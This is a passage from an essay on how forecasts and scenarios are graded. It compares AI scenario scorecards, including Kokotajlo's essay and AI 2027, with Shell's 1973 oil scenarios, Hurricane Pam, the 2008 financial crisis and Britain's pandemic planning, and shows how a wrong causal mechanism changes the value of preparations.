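Anthropic's Claude did most of the work on one scorecard, from March 2026, with a person supplying the prompts and Google's Gemini checking for mistakes. The scorecard listed AI revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure at the time was $60 billion, but the deadline was still three months away. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. The forecast therefore came true almost on time if it was about the whole industry, but was still a miss if it was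 about a single company.

The other scorecard, published at the two-year mark, covers eight broad predictions. It lists three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction marked wrong was that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best private ones.

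Here the grader considered the claim's role in the argument. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard their methods and models because he thought secrecy would keep the technology from rivals. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy delays rivals but does little else. The prediction holds on a narrow reading, since the best models are still private. The grader rejected that reading because the policy advice depends on the broader one. The same test of generality suits Kokotajlo's Diplomacy step.

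The grader also said in advance that the verdict would return to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A reader objected that the open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the private companies' advantage. The grader partly conceded that the miss was not clear-cut, and in another discussion wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be fairer, though a single scorecard label can't record both judgments.

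### What half credit does

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field, not a scenario, but each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year. It grades 69 of its own predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed some condition. The event may have been the wrong size, a threshold may have been nearly reached, or a different actor may have caused the predicted trend. The writers publish two totals, one of them counting each partial as half correct. The table adds a third, counting partials as fully correct.

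| Partials count as | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 48% | 20% |
| Half | 57% | 45% |
| Hits | 67% | 70% |

The choice moves the overall score by up to 19 points and the score for 2025 by 50. Half credit also hides why a prediction fell short. A prediction that names the wrong actor, which is the error closest to getting the mechanism wrong, earns the same half credit as one that gives a slightly high number. Half credit also rewards authors for adding detail they don't believe, which matters more for stories than for one-line predictions.

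Timing caused many of the outright misses. In 2018, the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The writers defend the strict deadline by arguing that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can be wrong about timing.

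These results also complicate Nardo's split between technology and politics. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, those about research scored 63% and those about geopolitics 38%, as Nardo would expect, but those about policy scored 67%. The tracker of *AI 2027* likewise showed governance predictions running early. The analysis included only six predictions about policy and four about geopolitics, so choosing one or two different questions could have reversed the pattern.

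### Choosing, counting and comparing

The State of AI Report fixes its predictions in advance and never edits the wording, but with a story, the grader chooses the claims after seeing what happened. The 2025 grader of Kokotajlo's essay used o3-mini to extract predictions from the text and accepted 23 of the 29 it produced. Two of the 23 were claims the grader had overlooked, including one about 2022 that appeared in the chapter for 2024. Honest graders can draw up different lists from the same story, and a grader's existing opinion of the author can affect the list without the grader noticing.

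Long lists also look like more evidence than they are, because a scenario's claims tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of 35 claims had a correlation of 0.2, their average would be about as informative as that of

35 / (1 + 34 × 0.2) = 4.5

independent claims. A mechanism suffers from the opposite problem, since a step that supports half the story still counts as one claim, if it counts at all.

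Most of the graders also have a stake in the result. The AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report grade themselves, and FutureSearch helped with the forecast it reviewed. The person behind the *AI 2027* tracker hopes to create a sense of urgency about AI safety. Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's earlier essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of its period. That may be fair, but a stricter grader would want a list of the errors about cause that "garbled" covers. A stake in the result doesn't always make a grader generous, as the AI Futures Project showed by choosing the lower average, but readers should still look at the individual verdicts before they rely on the total.

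Few of the gradings compare a scenario's accuracy with that of other forecasts. A partial comparison is possible for 2025, because 421 people answered fixed questions about that year in a survey that Epoch AI later analyzed. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* came much closer, forecasting $18 billion for a company that earned about $20 billion, though it was written a few months after the survey. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench. The survey's median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, against an actual 81%, and the scenario's forecast for the middle of the year was more than ten points too high. *AI 2027* therefore made a common mistake on coding but was unusually accurate on revenue.

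Todd makes a similar comparison over 18 months and finds that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By that standard, a scenario is one of the most accurate forecasts available when events move at 70% to 90% of its pace. Todd adds that *AI 2027* shows the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected events to move at somewhat less than 100% of its pace.

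These comparisons cover only outcomes, because the survey's 421 forecasters weren't asked how the benchmark scores would rise. To judge whether agents learning from code and mathematics was hard to foresee in 2021, a grader would need other people's guesses from that year about how agents would learn. None of these gradings includes any.

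## How scenario planners judge a scenario

All these graders compared stories with events. People who write scenarios for companies and governments mostly think this is the wrong test. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, two former planners at the oil company Shell, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Planners want to prepare people for several futures at once, so getting the cause wrong bothers them only if someone prepared badly because of it. But planners disagree about what a scenario is for and whether it should have a probability.

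### Four schools

Herman Kahn developed scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where he studied nuclear war for the American military. He had no record of nuclear wars from which to calculate odds, so he wrote out how one might start and what each side could do at every step. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causal processes and decision points. The mechanism is central to such a scenario but doesn't have to come true. Their baseline was a "surprise-free" projection, though they thought it very unlikely that 33 years would pass without a surprise. For Kahn, a scenario succeeded if readers noticed dangers and choices they had missed.

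Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on British government files and the papers of Shell's planner Pierre Wack. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland turned Kahn's approach into what planners now call *intuitive logics*. A team writes a few contrasting stories, usually without probabilities, to change what managers take for granted. Intuitive logics is still the standard method, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

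The French school, *la prospective*, does use probabilities. Michel Godet, its best-known recent figure, treats a scenario as a way to guide present action by describing possible and desirable futures. He wants scenarios to be relevant, coherent, likely, important and transparent. In one of his methods, experts estimate the probability of each of several hypotheses, both alone and given each of the others. A program then makes the answers consistent and ranks the combinations. Six yes-or-no hypotheses give 64 combinations. If a team writes up four of these with a combined probability of 35%, it knows that the other 60, a kind of catch-all, hold the remaining 65%. However, even this method can produce a likely set of futures with the wrong causal links between events.

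Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND start from a plan instead of a story. Forecasts suit decisions that maximize expected net benefits over all possible results and their probabilities, which *Scenario Planning* (Peterson et al., 2003) calls optimal decisions. Lempert's *robust decision making* is for cases where nobody can agree on those probabilities. Analysts run a computer model through thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which the plan fails, and they treat those conditions as the scenario.

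In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Benjamin Bryant and Lempert proposed measures of how good such a scenario is. Suppose a plan fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. Fast growth in demand and no new supplies occur together in 80 runs, and the plan fails in 60 of those. A scenario defined by that combination has a *coverage* of 60%, because it contains 60 of the 100 failures, and a *density* of 75%, because the plan fails in 60 of its 80 runs.

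The managers consider probability last. If their plan would lose $10 million in this scenario and nothing otherwise, and a safer plan would avoid that loss but cost an extra $2 million in every case, the safer plan is worth choosing if the scenario is more than 20% likely. The managers only have to decide whether the probability is above 20%. A scenario of this kind succeeds if it leads to a better decision, but the whole exercise depends on the model, because any mechanism the model leaves out will be missing from all thousand runs.

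### Shell's oil scenarios

Shell's scenarios for the 1973 oil shock are scenario planning's most famous success. Wack (1985) gives his own account of them in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. His team's first set, in 1971, was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top managers couldn't see how to use it. The team then studied the people who controlled the oil.

The planners considered how much oil each exporting country had and how much extra revenue it could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had the oil but couldn't spend all the money, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money but would soon be using up its reserves faster than companies found new oil, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Meanwhile, the importing countries needed more oil every year. American gas production had levelled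 off, nuclear plants were late, and Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year. By 1976, most exporters would be pumping as much as they could, and the others wouldn't want to pump more.

In September 1972, Wack presented six scenarios in two families. In the three family A scenarios, oil supply was disrupted and prices rose steeply by the end of 1975, when exporters were due to renegotiate the Tehran agreement on their share of oil revenue. They differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody solved the resulting problems. Wack included the family B scenarios, in which there was enough oil, mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual.

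One scenario became known at Shell as the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was finding enough oil in every oil region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region. If there were four regions and the finds were independent, the chance of succeeding in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The second miracle was that exporters would happily use up their oil to suit their customers. The third was that nothing would go wrong. There could be no wars in the region, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because no country would have spare capacity to make up a shortfall.

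By 1973, Wack's team had dropped family B. They admitted that they didn't know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how people would react, but Wack wrote that "we knew it would happen."

### Right mechanism, wrong trigger

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Within two weeks, the Gulf exporters had raised their prices, and Arab producers had begun to cut output and stop shipments to the United States. By January, the official price of Gulf oil was above $11 a barrel, about four times what it had been before the war.

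| | Shell's scenarios | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Demand outgrows spare capacity | The same |
| Exporters' motives | To make the oil last and earn more from it | The same, and to put pressure on Israel's allies |
| Trigger | Renegotiation of the Tehran agreement in 1975 | War in October 1973 |
| Price per barrel | At most $6.15 | More than $11 by January 1974 |

The $6.15 figure comes from *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, found it in the most extreme scenario in the company's planning book of January 1973.

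Whether Shell's planners had the mechanism right depends on what caused the shock, which historians still dispute. Nuno Luis Madureira sets out three explanations in Bösch and Graf (2014), *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*. The first, a political one, is that the leaders of Egypt and Saudi Arabia used oil as part of their war strategy. The second is that demand had outgrown supply while long-term agreements held prices down, so prices would have jumped anyway. The third is that governments were taking control of their oil from foreign companies and began to treat it as a limited asset worth saving. Wack's story combines the second and third, with almost no role for the first.

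The best evidence for Wack is the failure of an earlier embargo, which Arab exporters tried in 1967, when other countries had spare capacity. Buyers also got round the 1973 embargo fairly easily, by switching suppliers. The damage came from the cut in total output, about five million barrels a day, which other producers couldn't replace. Some exporters had also begun to limit output before the war. Libya cut its production from 3.7 million barrels a day to 2.9 million within five months in 1970, and Kuwait froze its output after members of parliament accused the oil company of misreporting the country's reserves.

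The best evidence against Wack's explanation is Saudi Arabia, the largest Arab exporter. Its output rose from 3.2 million barrels a day in January 1970 to 8.3 million in September 1973. Falling pressure in the oilfields was starting to limit further growth, but the country wasn't yet holding back for the reasons Wack gave. It cut production when the war gave it a political reason to do so.

On balance, the error was mainly in the trigger. If we move the disruption to October 1973 and replace the negotiation with a war, most of Wack's story still works, including its explanation of why the exporters had so much power and why other suppliers couldn't help. The three-miracles scenario listed a war among the things that could go wrong. But the war also gave Arab governments a reason to act together and at once, which probably helps explain why the price rose so far beyond Shell's worst case.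 For a reader who thinks the cuts would never have come without the war, this is a mechanism miss.

### Who deserves the credit

Shell (2013) says in an anniversary brochure that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". According to Wack, the company warned the governments of importing countries about what was coming, told its exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and told its refiners to expect slow growth. It also gave its national companies more freedom in how they responded to the shock.

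Wack's own account of the scenarios' influence at Shell is more modest than the legend. In the months after the September 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He writes that the events of October 1973 convinced the remaining doubters, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the embargo. He also says simulations led Shell to prepare for an unusually severe downturn, but Jefferson remembers that the effects on growth and inflation were worse than Shell's operating companies had expected.

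The documents also leave the timing unclear. Wack calls his 1973 scenarios "the Rapids" and compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water ahead, but Jefferson says the term first appeared in a planning book of October 1974, a year after the oil shock. A grader who relied on Wack's article might credit the planners with a warning they wrote, or at least named, after the shock.

The historian Bretton Fosbrook (2017) argues in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that business journalists and publishers built Wack's reputation as a visionary from the late 1980s. For example, a 2003 profile in strategy+business credits scenario planning with alerting Shell to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse in oil prices and the fall of the Soviet Union. Fosbrook questions the link between scenarios and Shell's financial success, and notes that former Shell planners treat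 the prediction of the oil crises as an urban legend. In *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson (2021) describes a "mythologization" of the scenarios. She argues that Shell used them to persuade managers, governments and the public that oil companies had a lasting role. If so, the scenarios could succeed as persuasion whether or not they were accurate.

Turnbull accepts much of this criticism but finds from Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence Shell. He also finds that they affected how the British government responded to the crisis, partly because former Shell employees worked in the government. He says Wack's scenario placed the crisis about two years too late, which agrees with Wack's account.

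Like Shell's planners, James Akins, an energy official at the US State Department, expected exporters to hold back oil and prices to rise sharply. He published his warning in April 1973 and, like them, missed the date and size of the shock. According to Madureira, he reached his view from recent history and his contacts in the Middle East, without writing a set of scenarios. This suggests that the planners succeeded because they studied what exporters wanted, though the scenario format may have helped them persuade managers.

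### Plausibility

Planners don't expect any one story to come true, so they need another way to reject bad ones. They usually require a scenario to be *plausible*, meaning that informed people can believe it might happen. Chermack and colleagues describe a study in which Wade and others also judged scenarios on coherence, internal consistency, transparency, creativity and relevance. A reader can check all of these immediately instead of waiting years for a score.

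However, people find a future plausible when it fits what they already believe, and scenario planning is supposed to change those beliefs. A Shell study of oil revenues in January 1971 included no price above $2.75 a barrel for 1975, and the actual price would have looked absurd at the time. Chermack and colleagues also describe an exercise at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote scenarios in which private companies played a growing part in human spaceflight. The center's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2020, a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts into orbit.

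Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether a mechanism is right. A plausible cause can make a story more convincing than it should be, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Kokotajlo's Diplomacy story would have seemed plausible in 2021.

The three-miracles scenario shows a better use of the standard. Each oil discovery was believable on its own, and the scenario stopped being believable only when Wack's team listed everything that had to happen together. Planners can use this method to reject a bad story, but a story that passes isn't necessarily likely.

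### Do the exercises change anyone's judgment?

If scenarios are meant to change how people think, planners need evidence that they do, but for a long time planners collected little. Wack's 1985 articles are among the most cited in the field, but Burt (2010), in a paper on what Wack called "the gentle art of re-perceiving", found a lack of later research testing his ideas. A year later, the handbook *Scenario Planning in Organizations* stated that no other text on the subject dealt with how to assess a scenario project's impact.

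The few experiments on scenarios give mixed results. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol (1987) found that using multiple scenarios didn't make people's sales forecasts more accurate. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested about 250 management students. Those who went through a scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded, and their decisions scored higher on a measure of quality. But students working on a case don't have careers or budgets at stake. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied professionals who plan freight transport. After considering an investment in several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options, but they didn't become consistently less confident in their judgments. These results give some support to the claim that scenarios change decisions, but much less to the claim that they cure overconfidence.

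In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that working through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan distorted experts' probability estimates. Each future came to seem more likely as they imagined it, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, although foxes usually forecast better.

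Suppose an expert gives three possible futures probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After a scenario exercise, the expert gives them 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Scaled back to 100%, these become 43%, 32% and 25%. If the first set was accurate, the expert's average log score falls from −0.90 to −0.99. But if the least likely future happens, the exercise improves the score from −2.30 to −1.39. The exercise therefore helps people who were too sure of the obvious future and harms those who already had the odds about right. Planners mostly work with managers they suspect of being too sure, so the exercise may be worthwhile, but planners seldom check whether it is.

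Field studies come closer to real decisions but can't easily isolate the effect of a scenario. Wade and colleagues examined the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies in six industries. Most gave few details about how they had built or used the scenarios, and only some could show a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. At the Johnson Space Center, the rejected scenarios seem to have had a delayed effect. The center later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist, in line with the scenario in which it worked with commercial and international partners. But private spaceflight was growing anyway, and the study had no comparison center that hadn't used scenarios. The researcher who led the study had worked at NASA for more than three decades and knew the people involved.

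Shell's later record is mixed too. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the company's scenarios had missed some major developments. None of these studies measures how much using scenarios adds to a company's earnings, so the claim that scenarios improve performance is still mostly unproven.

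### The kind of cause a story contains

In the usual intuitive logics exercise, a team picks two important uncertainties, combines them to make four futures, and writes a chain of events that leads to each. In *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics Scenario Planning Method for a More Comprehensive Analysis of Causation* (2017), James Derbyshire and George Wright object that this concentrates on what Aristotle called *efficient causes*, the events that bring about other events. They want planners to consider Aristotle's other three kinds of cause as well: what a thing is made of, how it is organized, and what purpose it serves.

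In the oil shock, the war was an efficient cause. The other three kinds of cause would be the reserves in the ground, a market with no spare capacity, and the exporters' wish to make their oil last. Only the war was hard to foresee. A team that writes only chains of events will therefore be most specific about triggers, which it is most likely to get wrong. It may barely mention the drivers that would remain if the trigger were different.

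This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Wack, because his team studied the exporters' purposes and the market's structure before writing any stories. It applies better to later workshops that copied the format without the months of analysis. It also applies to Kokotajlo's essay, which named one game as the way to useful agents but mentioned investors' money and cheaper computing mostly as background.

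### Can a scenario fail?

A set of scenarios can look impossible to refute because it covers opposite outcomes, such as oil prices rising in one family of scenarios and not in another. A planner who says that none of the stories was a prediction can still take credit for those that come true and dismiss the rest, much as Tetlock's experts excused their failed forecasts.

Planners reply that scenarios can fail, but by a different standard. A set fails if managers can't use it. Wack judged his own 1972 scenarios this way, calling the small response to them a shock and later describing the set as clumsy, with too many stories and no memorable names. In *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, his second article of 1985, he recalls telling a well-known futurist that a set of six scenarios was "impenetrable" and that managers wouldn't know what to do with it. A set can also fail because the future falls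 outside all its stories, as the price of oil did in 1973.

This is a fair defense of stories that planners really treat as possibilities, but it doesn't cover everything Wack wrote. He divided the future into uncertainties and *predetermined elements*, whose causes have already occurred. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream certain within days. He counted the oil disruption as predetermined, and calling an event certain is making a forecast. A grader can score those claims like any other forecast and judge the rest of the set by how much of the future it covered.

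Planners cannot avoid probabilities once someone has to act. In 1973, Wack's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could measure how much they would regret having prepared too early. But managers can't weigh that regret against the harm of being unprepared without some idea of how likely a delay is. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argues more generally that every policy is a prediction. For example, a company that stops building refineries is betting on slow growth, even if its planners don't call slow growth a forecast.

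### Joining stories to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock want planners and forecasters to work together. Planners write several contrasting futures, identify early signs of each, and turn those signs into clusters of tournament questions. Forecasters then put probabilities on the answers. As the answers come in, decision makers can see which future is becoming more likely.

Suppose a planner in 1972 thought Wack's two families of scenarios equally likely. The planner also thought that Kuwait had a 60% chance of limiting its output soon if family A was right, and a 20% chance if family B was. When Kuwait did so, the probability of family A would have risen to

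0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

If the question had closed in time, this would have been useful evidence more than a year before the shock, and it would have tested the driver without requiring anyone to foresee a war. The proposal therefore lets planners find out that a mechanism is wrong before the outcome arrives. It works only if the sign is much more likely in one future than in the others. Planners can also choose a sign because they believe in a false link, such as the one from Diplomacy to useful agents.

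Kokotajlo does the reverse, using stories to improve forecasts. He told Collier that he encourages everybody to do ordinary probability forecasting and that narrative is "a complement to it rather than a substitute". Writing a possibility out in full can expose plot holes. It can also show that a future he had dismissed as crazy consists of steps that each make sense, and he then takes it more seriously.

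He also finds questions he wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Once millions of people in his essay were talking to chatbots, he had to decide what the chatbots would say about themselves. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having feelings, then move towards more interesting answers because users were dissatisfied. He was right about the first step. Companies later tried different personalities, but he now thinks he gave market forces too much weight. Few people were asking the question in 2021, and a tournament can only score questions that someone has written.

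The essay is weaker evidence that writing exposes gaps. Writing out the Diplomacy step in detail didn't lead Kokotajlo to the training tasks that developers used, or alert him to the cost of companions that play video games. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side. He could have done that math in 2021, but the story read well enough without it.

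## What a wrong mechanism costs those who planned on it

Suppose an official read Kokotajlo's essay in 2021 and wanted to delay useful AI agents to give lawmakers more time to prepare. Based on the essay, the obvious step would have been to stop AI labs from training models on games. But the labs would have kept training them on code and mathematics, and agents would still have gone on sale in 2025, about when the essay predicted.

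### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that something is true from making it true, which he calls an *intervention*. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle up won't prevent one. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | low reading) is high, but P(storm | do(low reading)) is just the usual chance of a storm.

A forecaster can do well by estimating how likely an outcome is given what has been observed, but someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know how likely it would be if they intervened, and that depends on what causes it. How much a wrong mechanism harms a plan therefore depends on where in the causal chain the planner's response takes effect.

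Some responses *limit the consequences*. Rescue boats, bank capital and spare hospital beds help once harm occurs, mostly regardless of what caused it. Shell's advice to its refiners to expect slow growth was sound whether a negotiation or a war set off the oil shock. The cause can still matter a little, because it affects how fast the harm develops and how long it lasts.

Prevention has to act on the path to the outcome, so it fails if the planner has the wrong path. Watching for early signs depends on knowing the path's first steps. An observer who watches for the wrong steps may see nothing until it's too late, or raise the alarm about something harmless.

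A planner can also try to weaken a driver that several paths share. A limit on computing power in 2021 would probably have delayed agents whichever tasks the labs trained on. Such measures still work when the planner is wrong about the mechanism, but they tend to require large sacrifices, because the same driver usually produces things that people want.

### Blocking one path or softening the blow

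Suppose a harm of 100 units has a probability of 0.5, and a planner can choose between two measures that cost 10 each. Blocking path A averts 90 units if the harm comes by path A, and nothing otherwise. Limiting the consequences averts 50 on any path. If s is path A's share, meaning the probability that the harm comes by A if it comes at all, the expected gains are

blocking: 0.5 × s × 90 − 10 = 45s − 10

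limiting: 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15

With a share of 0.9, blocking gains 30.5, about twice as much as limiting. With a share of 0.3, it gains only 3.5. The two gain the same amount at a share of 25/45, or about 0.56, and blocking is worse than doing nothing when the share is below 0.22.

The planner could also pay for both measures. If limiting the consequences halves whatever harm remains, the two together avert 95 units on path A and 50 on any other, for an expected gain of 5 + 22.5s. Or the planner could spend 1 unit watching for path A's first step, and pay to limit the consequences only if that step appears. If it appears exactly when harm is coming by path A, and early enough to act, the expected gain is 0.5 × s × (50 − 10) − 1 = 20s − 1.

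| A's share | Block A | Limit | Do both | Wait for A's first step, then limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30.5 | 15 | 25.3 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 15 | 18.5 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 15 | 11.8 | 5 |

A planner who is unsure of the mechanism has a reason to do both, since that is the best choice when the share is between about 0.44 and 0.67. Waiting is better than limiting immediately only if the share is above 0.8. A shelter works on any path, but if someone will open it only after the right warning, it depends on the mechanism as much as prevention does.

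A planner who thinks the share is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will block path A and end up 11.5 units worse off, on average, than by limiting the consequences. The opposite mistake leaves the planner 15.5 units worse off. Ignoring a good mechanism can therefore be as damaging as trusting a bad one. The gap can be larger in a single case. If the harm comes by another path, the planner who blocked A loses 110 units, including the cost of the measure, while the one who limited the consequences loses 60.

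### Hurricane Pam and the canal walls

In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered about 300 officials in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushes water over the levees around New Orleans and leaves much of the city under 10 to 20 feet of water. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

Madhu Beriwal, whose company developed the scenario, compared the two at a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006).

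| | Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Oil refineries shut | 9 | 7 |
| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| People who lost electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Share of people who left beforehand | 36% | 80% to 90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | 1,100 known in Louisiana, with 3,000 to 4,000 people missing |

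Beriwal had a stake in a good match, and she warned that nobody had yet validated the evacuation figure. Even so, the forecasts are impressive, except those for deaths and evacuation.

The mechanism was partly wrong, because Pam's planners had water pour over levees that stayed standing. The committee's chairman, Susan Collins, said that Louisiana had left out the possibility of a breach after FEMA cut the exercise's budget. In Katrina, walls along two drainage canals gave way and water flooded the heart of the city. *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, a chapter of the committee's final report, explains that the water hadn't reached the top of those walls. On the 17th Street Canal, the water pushed a wall outwards, which opened a gap between the wall and the earth bank. Water rushed into the gap and pressed on the wall's underground supports until a weak layer of clay slid and took the bank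 with it.

According to the National Academies, the official engineering inquiry attributed all but four of the major breaches to overtopping and the erosion that followed. Pam's mechanism was therefore right for most of the major breaches, although the scenario didn't include the erosion. But the mechanism didn't cover the failures that flooded the city centre.

The preparations that worked all limited the consequences of the flooding. At the workshops, officials developed a "lily-pad" method, in which one team takes people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground and another moves them on to shelters or medical stations. Beriwal estimated that rescuers brought out between 60,000 and 100,000 people this way. Rescuers would have needed the method just as much if the water had come over a wall instead of through it.

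*Hurricane Pam*, another chapter of the committee's report, calls the method only half successful, because many people then waited for days on dry ground without food, water or transport. The planners had foreseen this too. At a workshop in July 2005, they wrote a timeline that had 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall, but noted that the transport planning was less than 10% done. Nobody arranged the buses. FEMA had postponed an earlier session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. The biggest failures of the response therefore had little to do with the mechanism, because officials knew what they would need but hadn't finished getting it.

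The mechanism would have mattered for prevention. Someone who believed Pam's mechanism might have raised the walls, or laid concrete behind them so that spilled water couldn't wash the soil away. The concrete would have helped in the eastern districts, but neither measure would have saved the canal walls. Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina* notes that these gave way before the water reached the level they were designed to withstand. They needed better foundations, or gates to keep the surge out of the canals.

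The two mechanisms also had different early signs. People who feared overtopping watched the forecast height of the surge, but the sign of weak foundations was water seeping up through the ground. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report on Katrina, describes residents beside the 17th Street Canal who reported water seeping into their yards months before the storm. The local levee boards also had no system to warn of a breach, and officials struggled to confirm that the walls had failed. The mechanism affected even the attempt to limit the damage, because water stops spilling over a wall when the surge falls but keeps coming through a hole until someone closes it or the levels even out.

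Three days after Hurricane Katrina made landfall, President George W. Bush said, "I don't think anyone anticipated the breach of the levees." The Senate committee found that a report warning of "severe flooding and/or levee breaching" had reached the White House hours before the storm hit. But even if nobody had expected a breach, that would have excused only the failure to strengthen the canal walls, not the missing buses, which people stranded by overtopping would also have needed.

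### The dollar crisis that didn't come

Before 2008, many economists expected the next financial crisis to start with the dollar. The United States was buying far more from abroad than it sold, and by 2006 its external deficit had reached about 6% of its output. In 2005, Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser warned that foreign central banks might soon stop lending on this scale. If they did, the two warned, the dollar would fall sharply, American interest rates would jump, and a recession would follow.

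A deep recession did come, but it started with American mortgages. Banks had borrowed heavily to hold securities backed by home loans, and when homeowners defaulted, lenders could no longer tell which banks were safe. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, frightened investors bought dollars and American government bonds. The dollar rose, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from about 4% in mid-2008 to just over 2% at the end of the year. Foreign banks ran so short of dollars that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent other central banks more than $500 billion.

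An investor who had prepared for a dollar crisis by selling dollars and American government bonds would have sold what other people rushed to buy. To prevent such a crisis, many officials wanted China to let its currency rise so that Americans would buy fewer Chinese goods. China let it rise by about a fifth between 2005 and 2008, and the American deficit began to shrink, but the financial crisis came anyway. Tighter limits on how much banks could borrow would have addressed the actual mechanism. Watching for early signs of a dollar crisis would also have misled people in 2006 and early 2007, when foreign central banks were still buying American debt but mortgage defaults were already rising.

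Banks with plenty of capital and households with little debt were safer on either path. That was the useful part of the warning, and people could have acted on it without having an opinion about exchange rates.

Foreign lending was probably part of the cause, as defenders of the dollar story argue, because it held down interest rates and so fed the housing boom. But European banks also bought huge amounts of the mortgage securities, although the euro area as a whole had no large surplus to invest. Roubini himself was warning about housing and banks by 2006, and anyone who followed that warning instead of his earlier one about the dollar would have been much better prepared.

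### The wrong pandemic

British governments had prepared for a pandemic for years, and in 2019 many people thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries. The public inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because officials had planned for influenza and Covid-19 came from a coronavirus. It also found that the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, as soon as it had to use it.

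The kind of virus changes which responses work. Influenza spreads quickly, and symptoms usually appear about two days after infection, so there is little time to find a patient's contacts before they infect others. The 2011 planners assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services going. Covid-19 initially took about five days to cause symptoms, which left more time for contact tracing, though people could still pass the virus on before they felt ill.

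Hallett found that Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand to meet a pandemic. British planners had the wrong mechanism in mind and had ruled out prevention. South Korea did much better. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, it had changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests into use quickly.

Other preparations were more useful the less they depended on which virus caused the pandemic. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, which don't work against a coronavirus. But officials had also drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and in March 2020 they turned it into the Coronavirus Act within weeks. They could reuse it because measures such as letting retired nurses return to work help whichever virus is filling the hospitals.

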